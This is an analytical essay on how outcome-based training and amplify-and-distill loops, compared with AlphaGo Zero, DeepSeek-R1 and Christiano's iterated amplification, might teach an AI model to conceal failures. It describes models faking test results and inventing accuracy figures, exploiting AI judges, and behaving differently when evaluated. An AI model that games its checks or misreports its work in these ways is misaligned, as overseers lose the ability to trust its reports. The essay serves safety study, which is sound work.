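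A very large penalty would deter faking, but it could also deter honest claims of success, because judges sometimes flag honest work. Suppose the judge wrongly flags a genuine success with probability $f$. Claiming that success then earns $(1-f) - fp$, which beats reporting a failure only if $f$ is below $(1-h)/(1+p)$, the same threshold as before. The developer has to set $h$ and $p$ so that this threshold falls between $f$ and $c$, the rate at which the judge catches fakes. If the judge catches 30% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real successes, a threshold of 10% is suitable, so the last row of the table would work. But if the judge cannot tell fakes from real successes, then $c = f$, and no combination of reward and penalty makes honesty score higher in both cases. This is a more exact form of the claim in *AI 2027* that the training produces honesty only where somebody can check.

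Fakes also vary in quality, and Ngo and colleagues write that "Penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior." For example, with $h = 0.2$ and $p = 2$, a crude fake that the judge catches 80% of the time earns −1.4 on average, while a subtle one that it catches 10% of the time earns 0.7. Training on these scores would remove the crude fakes and encourage the subtle ones.

### How fast the habit grows

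The inequality gives the direction in which training pushes. For the speed, let $s$ be the model's success rate and $d$ the share of its failures that it conceals. Its average score per attempt is

$$J = s + (1-s)\big[d\,((1-c)-cp) + (1-d)\,h\big]$$

Policy-gradient training changes the weights in the direction that raises $J$. A real network has billions of weights, but it helps to treat the tendency to conceal as one adjustable number, the log-odds $z = \ln\frac{d}{1-d}$. When $z$ changes, $d$ changes at the rate $d(1-d)$. Holding everything else fixed, the expected push on $z$ is

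$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = (1-s)\,d\,(1-d)\,\big[(1-c) - cp - h\big]$$

The bracketed term is the average gain from concealing a failure instead of admitting it. Its sign determines whether training pushes towards concealment or honesty, and the other terms affect only the speed.

If a model conceals 5% of its failures, $h = 0.1$, $p = 1$ and the judge catches 20% of fakes, the push is about 0.0024 on tasks that the model solves 90% of the time. On tasks that it solves 30% of the time, the push is 0.017, seven times as strong, because the model fails seven times as often. Harder work is often harder to check as well. If the judge catches only 10% of fakes on these tasks, the push rises to 0.023, about ten times the original figure.

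But hard tasks make concealment grow only if the judge catches too few of the fakes. If it catches 60% of them, the bracket is negative, and the extra failures push the model towards honesty seven times as fast.

The first premise can hold even as models improve. A model may eventually stop failing on any fixed set of tasks, but developers have little reason to keep training on tasks it always solves. Under the scheme that compares each attempt with the average of the others, four successes out of four give every attempt an adjusted score of zero, so the model learns nothing. Useful training needs some failures, and in the scenario OpenBrain keeps adding harder tasks.

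### Running the amplify-and-distill loop

A company can also make concealment more common by choosing which records the next model copies. Suppose again that a model conceals 5% of its failures. The company's filter keeps 60% of the concealed failures, because most of them look like successes, and 10% of the honest failure reports, perhaps because a few are instructive. The filter therefore multiplies the odds that a failure in the records is concealed by 0.6/0.1, or 6. If each new model copies the surviving records exactly, the share of failures it conceals rises from 5% to 24%, then 65%, then 92%.

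A better filter reverses the effect. If only 5% of concealed failures get through, the odds of concealment halve each round, and the rate of concealment falls from 5% to 2.6%, 1.3% and 0.7%. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show that the effect depends on the ratio between the two pass rates rather than on how strict the filter is overall. A filter that keeps 6% of concealed failures and 1% of honest reports discards far more data and still multiplies the odds by six.

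The count of false reports can be misleading. Suppose the model's success rate climbs from 20% to 98% over the same three rounds. Concealed failures would then fall from 4% of all its reports (5% of the 80% that fail) to 1.8% (92% of the 2% that fail). Users would receive fewer false reports, but when the model did fail, it would almost never admit it.

Selecting the best of many attempts adds another effect. Suppose the company samples 64 attempts at each task, and each has a 1% chance of being a fake that the judge cannot detect. At least one fake then appears in $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or 47%, of batches. How often a fake ends up in the training data depends on how many real successes it competes with:

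- If half of all attempts genuinely succeed, and the company picks at random among those that pass, about 2% of its picks are fakes.
- If one attempt in a thousand genuinely succeeds, about 91% of its picks are fakes.

The model cheats equally often in both cases. This is a good reason to worry about extending the loop to problems at the edge of a model's ability. A judge that favors impressive results would make the problem worse, because the facts don't limit how impressive a fabricated result can be.

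### Whether a model comes to want reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is a signal that changes a network, and that the network needn't end up with reward as its goal. This contradicts the common description of reinforcement learning as producing a model that tries to maximise its reward. Suppose a person presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a bin, and each press strengthens the computations about trash that led to that action. The AI may later learn that the button exists, but training has never strengthened a plan to press it.

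Turner also argues that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training task is also the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, but it didn't produce people who care mainly about spreading their genes.

This is a good objection to the idea that Alex must become a reward-maximiser. Cotra partly anticipates it by arguing that a model with other motives would also have reasons to seize control. The objection doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which assumes only that behaviour becomes more likely when a high score follows it, whatever the model was thinking at the time. Turner's account of how training works even supports the fourth premise.

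Kokotajlo points readers to the essay and to a reply in its comments by Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whose safety proposal gave IDA its name. Christiano argued that, for a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a rule like "do what I expect to earn reward" will tend to outscore "try to complete the task". He took this as a strong reason to expect training to produce the first rule, though he agreed that it wasn't a theorem. He thought a model would settle on the task itself only if reward matched task completion almost perfectly, and that a model trained on human ratings can nearly always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Turner answered that this explains why training ought to arrive at such a rule, but not how it would.

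Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the kind of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question on the forum LessWrong, records the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner later limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, but OpenBrain uses this kind of method to distill Agent-3.

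A more serious gap is that Turner had not yet analysed training that starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already read about tests, graders and rewards, so it can be thinking about the grader when it earns reward, and Turner accepts that training can then strengthen those thoughts. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero agent that read its checking script before inventing accuracy figures was paying attention to the grader, which gives some support to Christiano's side but doesn't show that the agent valued reward for its own sake.

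### Training that stops early

Even if concealing failures earns more reward, a model may finish training before it learns to do so. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning some kinds of reward hacking that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. If the model never conceals a failure, the term $d(1-d)$ makes the update zero, because there is no concealment to reinforce.

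Under this formula, concealment grows much more slowly when it starts out rare. If the other terms stay constant, moving from 0.01% concealment to 50% takes over 90 times as many updates as moving from 1% to 50%. A model that starts out very honest could therefore stay honest throughout training, even if the judge would have rewarded its lies.

Copying filtered records gives much less protection. In the loop above, the odds grow sixfold per round however rare concealment is, so a model that starts at 1% passes 50% in the third round and one that starts at 0.01% passes it in the sixth. The company has to generate enough attempts for the rare fakes to appear, but amplification is designed to produce huge numbers of attempts. Agent-3's training combines selection with policy gradients, so its behaviour would presumably fall between the two calculations. Copying filtered records is one way IDA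 could make a rare bad habit spread faster than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

The behavioral selection model compares the whole process to Bayesian inference, which multiplies prior odds by the weight of the evidence. The prior here covers everything else that shapes a model, such as its pretraining and how easily a network can represent a given motive. The sixfold factor in the loop multiplies the odds as evidence would. The outcome should therefore depend on both how honest the model was at the start and how strongly training favours concealment, so the highest-scoring behaviour will not necessarily prevail.

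Developers also test a model before they release it and change the training if they dislike the results. A habit that earns reward may fail those tests, a situation the essay calls a "double bind". The simple picture, in which a company trains a model once and deploys it, leaves out this testing. Testing helps most with dishonesty that the tests can reveal.

### Honest goals that also score well

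A model that tries to be honest can also earn a lot of reward. Kokotajlo gives this as a reason to doubt that training would produce some unintended goal, since pursuing the goals in the Spec is already a decent way to score well.

To see how much reward a model loses by being honest, suppose that $h = 0.2$ and $p = 1$. Suppose also that the judge would catch a fake nine times in ten in 95% of the model's failures, and one time in twenty in the other 5%.

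| Behaviour after a failure | Average reward |
|---|---:|
| Always admit it | 0.200 |
| Always conceal it | −0.715 |
| Conceal it only where the judge is weak | 0.235 |

Training would quickly remove the habit of always concealing. The selective model does best, and its behaviour resembles that of Agent-3, which is honest where somebody can check. An honest model would do equally well only if the remaining 5% of cases disappeared, which is Cotra's condition for a tie expressed in numbers.

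But the advantage is only 0.035 per failure, and it depends on the model recognising where the judge is weak. If the model conceals a failure where the judge is strong, its expected reward falls from 0.2 to −0.8. If it makes that mistake in about 4% of the well-checked cases, it would do just as well by admitting every failure. Ngo and colleagues expect models to get better at this as they learn more about their own situation. They found that an early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about matters such as its architecture and training. But a model could know such facts without knowing which lies a particular judge will miss.

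Some people have suggested to Cotra that honesty might be especially simple or natural for a network to learn, so that training would settle on it even if it earned somewhat less reward. She thinks it is dangerous to bet that deep learning will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model and yet favour nice behaviour that consistently earns less. Her reply is persuasive when the difference in reward is large, but less so when it is 0.035, because a strong initial habit of honesty might well persist despite a difference that small.

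Kokotajlo makes a related distinction between principles that reduce a model's reward and principles that don't. A model loses no reward by never threatening to kill its users, but it may get lower marks for helpfulness if it refuses to help with unethical schemes, so training would tend to weaken that second principle. Honesty about failure loses little reward unless the judge is poor, so a model might stay honest in some situations and not in others.

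### From a habit of concealment to a goal of deceiving

The argument so far shows at most that training could produce a habit, not a goal. Under Ngo and colleagues' definition, a model has a goal only if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently uses those predictions to choose actions that lead to the outcomes it favours. The claw did not need to do any of this to end up in front of the camera. Ngo and colleagues also cite digital organisms, simple self-copying programs, that evolved to recognise when researchers were evaluating them, stop the unwanted behaviour, and resume it afterwards. Selection alone can explain this, although the same behaviour in a person would be good evidence of a plan to deceive.

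The behavioral selection model presents an argument that varied training should strengthen a model's tendency to work out what would score well, because this approach can cope with new kinds of task and a collection of separate habits does badly on them. It also gives reasons to doubt the argument. Developers might use only a handful of reward functions, in which case a handful of habits would be enough, and habits are quicker to compute than plans. Even a general motive would not have to be a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a family of motives that would score well in training and finds no particular reason to single out reward-seeking.

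These distinctions matter because nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes afterwards, depending on the motive, as *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out. The post also says that the model leaves out an important factor, how an AI's own reflection affects its motives. In the scenario, Agent-3 has the habit and Agent-4 has the goal, so the numbers in this section apply mainly to Agent-3.

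The fifth premise, that the habit carries over, is the hardest to support by calculation. Habits can carry over in unexpected forms. In the maze experiment, for example, the network headed for the corner instead of the cheese. Similarly, a model that learned to conceal failures on coding tests might have learned to claim success everywhere, to claim it only when nobody can check, or just to satisfy coding tests.

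Agent-3's training makes this premise harder to accept. According to Kokotajlo, the vast majority of its training tasks are short, such as maths puzzles and coding challenges, and only a tiny portion last for weeks. In the scenario, Agent-3's skill carries over from the short tasks to the long ones. But a program can check the answers to many of the short tasks, so concealing a failure there would seldom earn more reward. For Agent-3 to become dishonest in its research reports, what it learns from a minority of badly judged tasks has to affect those reports more than what it learns from the well-judged majority. This could happen under the selective model above, but only if Agent-3 learns to tell the two kinds of task apart.

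*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) shares the scenario's view that later training brings out one character, the Assistant, from the many that a model can simulate. If so, rewarding a faked test result could make the model less honest well beyond testing, because a character who fakes results is probably dishonest in other ways too. But if the model treats the fake as an acceptable move in an artificial exercise, the same reward would be much weaker evidence that the Assistant is dishonest, and the model might fake results only in such exercises.

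## AlphaGo Zero and reasoning models: the same loop where answers can be checked

The best-known success of the amplify-and-distill loop is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used search to train itself. *AI 2027* credits its predecessor, AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's designers trained its networks first and added search only for playing.

### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a network from random weights, without examples of human play. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate, $v$, of who will win, from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win).

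The network alone plays on intuition. For amplification, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before each move. It runs 1,600 simulations per move, in about 0.4 seconds. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $P$ is the probability the network initially assigned to the move, $N$ is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and $Q$ is the average estimated value of the positions those simulations reached. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates highly and turns to others if those lead to positions with low estimates.

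Suppose the network gives move A a 60% probability and move B 10%, but A leads to a bad position a few moves later. The search might run 300 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. In the simplest setting, the program then plays B with probability 1,200/1,600, or 75%. That figure also becomes a training target, so the network learns to favour B without searching.

The program plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine the winner, $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

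$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ pulls the network's estimate towards the actual result. The logarithm term pulls the network's move probabilities, $\mathbf{p}$, towards those of the search, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the last term keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which supplies better targets.

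AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, a program that had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

The 40-day version had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 was rated 3,144 with search. Distillation had therefore put a lot of skill into the network, but the finished program still relied heavily on search.

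### What an exact referee rules out

AlphaGo Zero has almost no opportunity to make a false claim of success. It outputs moves, and no description of a losing move could make it win. The closest thing to a claim is its estimate $v$ of the game's result, and training penalises exaggerated estimates. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and a player wins from a certain position half the time, so the average result is 0. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of 1 in every game. An estimate of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04 after a win and 3.24 after a loss, which averages 1.64. An estimate equal to the average result always has the lowest average squared error.

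In terms of the earlier inequality, the referee catches every fake ($c=1$) and never rejects a real win ($f=0$), so a player gains nothing by faking a win. The rules also define the whole goal, which is to win under them, whereas a programmer's speed test stands in for something else the programmer wants. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) uses the program as an analogy for a safety proposal. In the discussion of it, a commenter pointed out that somebody eventually wins each game, and that this keeps the learning tied to reality.

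### Expert iteration

The general form of this loop is called expert iteration. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, developed it independently for Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. A slow "expert", usually a tree search, finds good moves, and a fast "apprentice", usually a neural network, learns to predict them. The trained apprentice then guides the search, making the expert stronger in the next round.

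Their experiments show how much one round can improve play. They trained a network to imitate a search that ran 10,000 simulations per move, until the network won 87 of 162 games against that search. When they used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the original search. Doubling the simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

According to Anthony and colleagues, the speed of learning is limited by how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how closely the new apprentice can match the expert. This applies only if the expert really is better. In Hex, anyone can check that by having the two play each other. If the only evidence is a judge's opinion, the apprentice may instead be learning whatever the judge overrates.

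### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and described the training in unusual detail that September in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that later took the most shortcuts in Thaman's tests, on mathematics, coding and logic problems. A program compared the model's final answers in mathematics with the known ones and ran a set of tests on its code. The model also earned reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right format, but nothing assessed the reasoning itself.

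For each question, the model made 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts, a very simple form of amplification, raised accuracy to 86.7%.

A reward like this gives the model no credit for a wrong answer, however confident, or for admitting that it couldn't solve the problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. After the algorithm's scaling, a correct attempt scores about +1.7, while a confident wrong answer and "I could not solve this" both score about −0.6. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than the admission. AlphaGo Zero learned to estimate its own chances of winning accurately because its training scored the estimate.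 R1-Zero's training scored only the answer, so the model had no reason to report its doubts, even if every answer was graded accurately.

The same training also made R1-Zero's reasoning, which sometimes mixed English with Chinese, hard to read, though nobody had rewarded either trait. For R1, the developers added a reward for staying in one language and accepted slightly worse performance as a result. Mixing languages is harmless, but it shows that training can change a model's behavior in any respect that the reward doesn't cover.

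Guo and colleagues decided against using learned reward models for reasoning tasks, whether to score final answers or individual steps. They had seen such reward models become vulnerable to reward hacking during large-scale training, and retraining them would have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. The paper's supplement describes a related difficulty, which was one reason for not using PPO's second network. In a long piece of reasoning, the model being trained may later revise or contradict what it wrote earlier, so a partial response is a poor guide to the final result. Scoring individual steps would be difficult for a similar reason, since a wrong step can be the start of a useful correction.

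The developers did use learned judges for general requests such as writing, where no program could check the answer. To train a judge of helpfulness, they had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, in random order to reduce bias towards whichever came first. They kept 66,000 pairs in which the preference was clear and the responses were similar in length. They still used the judges' preferences in only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead to reward hacking. In one run reported in the supplement, the helpfulness judge's scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming.

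This is direct evidence for part of the argument about Agent-3, that a model trained against an AI judge can become better at getting high scores from the judge and worse at real work. The developers measured programming ability and didn't test whether the model's statements were false, so the result isn't evidence of lying.

### Copying R1's work into other models

DeepSeek also carried out a real distillation step. After a first round of reinforcement learning, it selected good outputs by rejection sampling, combined them with other data, and trained the original pretrained model on this collection. The model from the first round had scored 74.0% on the AIME, and the newly trained one scored 78.1%. A final round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 79.8%. These are small differences on a short exam, but the newly trained model at least matched the earlier one by learning from selected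 examples.

The developers then used about 800,000 samples to train six smaller models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights. A 32-billion-weight model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME. Another model of that size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. Copying a stronger model's worked solutions therefore took less computation and produced better results, at least at this size.

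However, none of the six smaller models scored higher than R1 on the AIME. Distillation here gave smaller models an ability that R1 already had, while Agent-3's training needs distillation to produce a model that can do more than the last one. Because the smaller models learned purely by imitation, they would also have picked up any false statements in the selected solutions.

### Ord's argument for repeating the loop

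Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why a company might repeat this procedure many times. Giving a model ten times as much compute to answer a question often helps as much as giving it three to ten times as much compute in pretraining. But the company has to pay for the extra compute every time someone uses the model. If it trains a new model to reach the same answers without the long reasoning, it pays for that training once and can repeat the procedure from a better model. AI 2027 uses Ord's diagram to illustrate IDA.

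Ord treats AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept and says it is not at all clear that the method would work for language models. Progress might level off quickly, each round might take too long or need a larger model, or the engineering might take years. The method might work only for mathematics and coding.

For subjects without clear answers, Ord suggests that a company could generate many essays, edit them several times, and keep those that score best on originality, insight and "lack of detectable errors". Undetectable errors and lies would pass this filter. Repeating the loop with a better editor could make the surviving errors harder to find, unless the judge improved as quickly.

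### Judging work that has no answer key

In the scenario, AI judges become good enough for OpenBrain to use the loop on this kind of work. Developers can get a score without an answer key by asking a model which of two responses is better, or by training a separate model on such preferences, as DeepSeek did. They can also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of requirements to check one at a time. A rubric for a research report might require it to state how many runs failed. The judge can see whether the report gives a number, but it needs the experiment's logs to tell whether the number is true.

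*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on both their verdicts and their reasons. The researchers, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, presented it at the ACL conference in July 2026. Human experts had compared pairs of responses and explained their choices. The researchers split each explanation into separate points, usually three to seven, then had 19 models choose the better response and list five reasons. Another model counted how many of the experts' points each list contained. The best models found only about 40% of them, even though many models agreed with the experts' verdicts at similar rates.

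In one example, a user wanted short advertisements for a product called Tips, within a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred the response the experts had chosen. o3 cited the actual lengths and noted that the other response never named the product. o3-mini cited the heading "Under 100 Characters" and the use of emoji. The heading happened to be true, but o3-mini's reasons gave no sign that it had checked. A judge that works like this would reward a false heading just as readily, so it could reward a response that conceals a failure.

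Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model deliberately behaving well during training to hide other goals. Nothing in the experiment requires a judge to have hidden goals. A low score also doesn't prove that a judge's reasons are bad, since it might have noticed something valid that the experts left out. But the researchers also found that the way developers usually train judges makes the reasons worse:

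| Judge's training | Experts' points recovered, mixed tasks | Experts' points recovered, creative writing | Reasons that praise one response without comparing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before this training | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

This is outcome-based reward acting on the judge itself. Careful checking takes effort and often doesn't change the verdict, so training on verdicts did little to maintain it. Rewarding only the reasons didn't work either, because the judge then gave verdicts that contradicted them.

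Judges that gave better reasons also gave more accurate verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger of the two trained judges was right 75.7% of the time after training on verdicts alone and 82.0% after training on both verdicts and reasons. A rival judge that works from written principles, similar to a rubric, scored 81.4%. These rates are close to the 80% in the earlier example of how an imperfect judge can still improve a model's work.

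Wang and colleagues also tested that by using their judges to train another model. On a creative-writing benchmark, the model's score rose from 41% to 62% with the judge trained on verdicts and to 69% with the judge trained on both. So a judge with poor reasons can still produce a large improvement, as the scenario requires. The benchmark is from the Arena-Hard series, which also uses AI judges, so some of the gain may come from writing that appeals to them.

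The *AI 2027* scenario also depends on the judges' mistakes favouring work that only looks good. The experiment makes this more plausible, because training on verdicts increased the share of the judges' stated reasons that concerned style and length. But those reasons may not be what determined the verdicts, and the judges had no dishonest reports to catch. The experiment also covers models only up to the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models may well judge better, but they will also be judging more capable models.

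### How close this is to the scenario's IDA

DeepSeek's published training already included most of OpenBrain's procedure. Its models produced longer reasoning, made many attempts at each problem and learned from the successful ones by reinforcement. The developers then trained a fresh model on selected solutions.

AlphaGo Zero went through far more rounds than DeepSeek's model. Ord puts each of AlphaGo Zero's rounds at 25,000 games, which makes about 1,160 rounds for the 40-day run. DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model and trained it on selected outputs only once. Companies with stronger models publish less about their methods, so some may have privately run many more rounds than DeepSeek.

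R1 also lacks the kind of distillation that Ord and AI 2027 describe, in which a model learns to reach in one step answers that used to take a lot of thought. R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer during training, and R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem on 2024 competition problems. The smaller models learned from worked solutions that included the reasoning, so they too learned to think at length. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, could play strongly without any search.

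The largest difference for honesty between DeepSeek's training and OpenBrain's is how the work is judged. DeepSeek relied on exact checks for most of its reinforcement learning and limited its use of AI judges because it had seen models exploit them. It also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, where evaluating each attempt took too long. Guo and colleagues described training at scale without a reliable judge as an open problem. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 on long research projects without a reliable judge, and AI judges provide much of the reward. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such training could improve the work, but they give little reason to expect the judges to catch a well-written false report.

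## Christiano's iterated amplification: the original design and its safety aims

DeepSeek's developers left open how to train a model on work that nobody can reliably grade. Paul Christiano had worked on this problem years earlier at OpenAI because he thought training on unreliable grades would become dangerous. He called his proposal iterated amplification. Cotra, who later wrote the essay about Magma and Alex, explained it under the name "iterated distillation and amplification", which is also what *AI 2027* calls OpenBrain's method.

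Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. It takes about ten years to find out how well a design serves a city, so a developer training a model on this task will probably reward something quicker to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are. A model that pursues this measure hard enough might "maintain fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Preventing concealed failure was therefore part of the purpose of iterated amplification from the start.

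### Imitating people or rewarding results

Cotra illustrates the problem with a personal assistant. Under broad reinforcement learning, the assistant works for a while and then earns reward according to how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences. It can discover methods that no human assistant would think of. But satisfaction is only a proxy for good work, since a client who never hears about a missed deadline may be as satisfied as one whose assistant met it. Cotra warns that even an almost correct proxy could lead to disaster if the assistant is capable enough.

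The safer options stay close to what people already do. The assistant can imitate an expert or learn through narrow reinforcement learning, in which a person scores each choice by how reasonable it seems. This reward is process-based, like that of MONA, a training method Google DeepMind published in 2025, whereas broad reinforcement learning rewards outcomes. However, people can only demonstrate or endorse choices they understand, so an assistant trained either way won't become much better than they are.

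Christiano's idea was to keep the narrow training and make the teacher more capable.

### How the loop works

A human, H, first trains an assistant, A₀, to do the job as H would. Cotra assumes that imitation brings A₀ close to human ability, which was well beyond the systems of the time. A₀ has no ideas that H lacks, but it works much faster and can run as many copies.

H can now take on a larger job, such as running a client's affairs for a month, by splitting it up. One copy of A₀ looks for a good time for the client's regular team meetings, another orders lunch, and a third balances the budget. H reads their answers, settles any conflicts between them and puts the result together. H and the copies make up the amplified system, Amplify(H, A₀). A new assistant, A₁, then learns to produce the same results directly, and H uses copies of A₁ in the next round:

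$$A \leftarrow \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A))$$

Repetition makes the assistant powerful. Suppose the initial model is useless, H consults two copies of the latest model in each round, and each new model imitates the team perfectly. The first trained model then does the work of one person, the next does the work of three (H and two helpers), and the one after that does the work of seven. After $n$ rounds, the model does the work of $2^n - 1$ people. After 20 rounds, that is more than a million people, although H never coordinates more than two helpers.

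Training in this loop does not reward a month that merely looks successful. If the copy working on the budget cannot account for $200, an honest H tells the client, and A₁ learns to report missing money because H did. The system's honesty comes from H's behaviour in many small decisions, and it depends on every round of training preserving that behaviour.

Christiano wanted the assistant to try to do what its user wants and to be corrigible, meaning that it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour, and leaves them in control. It doesn't have to learn everything that people value. It might still paint a wall the wrong shade of blue, for example, but it wouldn't hide the mistake.

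### What the scheme needs

Cotra lists three conditions for the scheme to work, and warns that they may not be enough:

- Distillation preserves alignment. Training a faster copy adds no new aims and loses nothing important that H values.
- Amplification preserves alignment. If the copies are trying to do what H wants, so is the team that H builds from them.
- At least some people can keep getting better results by delegating, without reaching a ceiling, if they have enough time and helpers.

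The first two conditions are hard to meet with large teams. Suppose each copy gives a misleading answer once in every 1,000 answers, and one misleading answer ruins the whole job. A job that needs 1,000 copies then fails $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, of the time. Christiano's remedy, reliability amplification, has several copies do each piece of work and compares their answers. If three copies vote, a piece goes wrong only when at least two mislead. That happens about three times in a million, so the whole job fails about 0.3% of the time.

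This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A cleverly written email that misleads one copy will probably mislead all three, because they are the same model. To address this, Christiano proposed security amplification, which gives each copy so little information that a harmful input is unlikely to fit. One copy might read a single sentence of the email, while H sees only short answers from copies further down.

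### Five puzzles and no human

Christiano and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether the loop can learn at all without a reward or an answer key. They chose five puzzles that ordinary programs can solve, so they could check the results afterwards. They replaced H with a short hand-written program because, as OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) explained, a real person would have introduced complications at this stage.

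| Puzzle | What the model had to answer | Requests to the program |
|---|---|---:|
| Repeated shuffle | Where an item ends up after up to 63 repeats of one shuffle | 7,000 |
| Linked definitions | The value of a variable whose definition refers to other variables | 6,000 |
| Pattern sums | The total of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern | 10,000 |
| Connected groups | Which labelled group a point belongs to | 20,000 |
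| Shortest path | The number of steps between two points in a network | 24,000 |

In the repeated shuffle task, the program can look up where a single shuffle moves a card, and it can split a longer problem in half. To find where a card ends up after 63 shuffles, it queries the model for the card's position after 31, queries it again for where a card in that position goes after another 31, and looks up the last move. This fails at first because the model answers at random. But the program can work out two or three shuffles with look-ups alone, and the model learns those answers. The program can then use the model to handle four to seven shuffles, then eight to 15, and so on up to 63. By the end, the model answers in one step a question that would take the program 63 look-ups on its own.

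A second model learned to predict the program's decisions and replaced it for most of the training, so the researchers needed only thousands or tens of thousands of requests to the program for each puzzle. Ordinary supervised learning, in which the model sees the correct answers, took tens of millions of examples. The loop achieved comparable results and was at worst modestly slower. It used about twice as much computing per question, because producing each answer for the model to learn from took about as much computing as training on it.

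According to the paper's appendix, the program returns a question mark when the model's answers contradict each other or don't lead to a result, and the model learns to do the same. This bears directly on honesty because a guess in place of the question mark counts as an error, whereas under DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward a guess was always worth trying.

The program also checks some of the model's answers. In the shortest-path puzzle, it queries the model for the first point on the route and then looks up whether that point is next to the start. If it isn't, the program returns a question mark. This check doesn't catch a neighbouring point in the wrong direction, so the program has a separate procedure for comparing candidates.

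Christiano and colleagues were clear about the limits of these experiments. Every puzzle came with a known way to split it, so the results don't show whether people can split real problems or whether a model can learn how they do it. The model also needs practice on every kind of smaller question that comes up along the way, and for real work a developer would have to build that collection of questions. The experiments are even weaker evidence about dishonesty, because the program had no opinions for the model to flatter and the model got no reward for impressing it. They do show that a model can learn from a teacher that improves along with it, without an outside score.

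### How the scenario's version differs

| | Iterated amplification, as in the 2018 paper | IDA in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs amplification | A human, or a model trained to predict the human's decisions, who splits the question and combines the answers | Agent-3 itself, by thinking longer, using tools and consulting other AIs |
| Outside objective | None | Success at the task, according to tests or AI judges |
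| What is scored | How closely the model's answer matches the amplified system's | Whether an attempt succeeded and, on research tasks, how impressive it is |
| How distillation works | Supervised learning from the amplified system's answers | Policy-gradient reinforcement learning |
| Where honesty is meant to come from | The human's own decisions, which each round copies | Separate training on the Spec |

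According to Christiano and colleagues, the key difference between their method and expert iteration is that theirs has no external objective. By that standard, OpenBrain's method is closer to expert iteration, the procedure behind AlphaGo Zero. But Agent-3's research tasks have an external score that, unlike the result of a Go game, is not exact. Christiano was trying to avoid relying on this kind of score.

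In Christiano's design, the teacher should also be stronger than the student. The amplified system is stronger than the model it teaches, because the model only approximates the whole team, using less compute. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps the two steps of the loop but drops this requirement, and Agent-3 helps to judge the more capable Agent-4.

### Learning from approval

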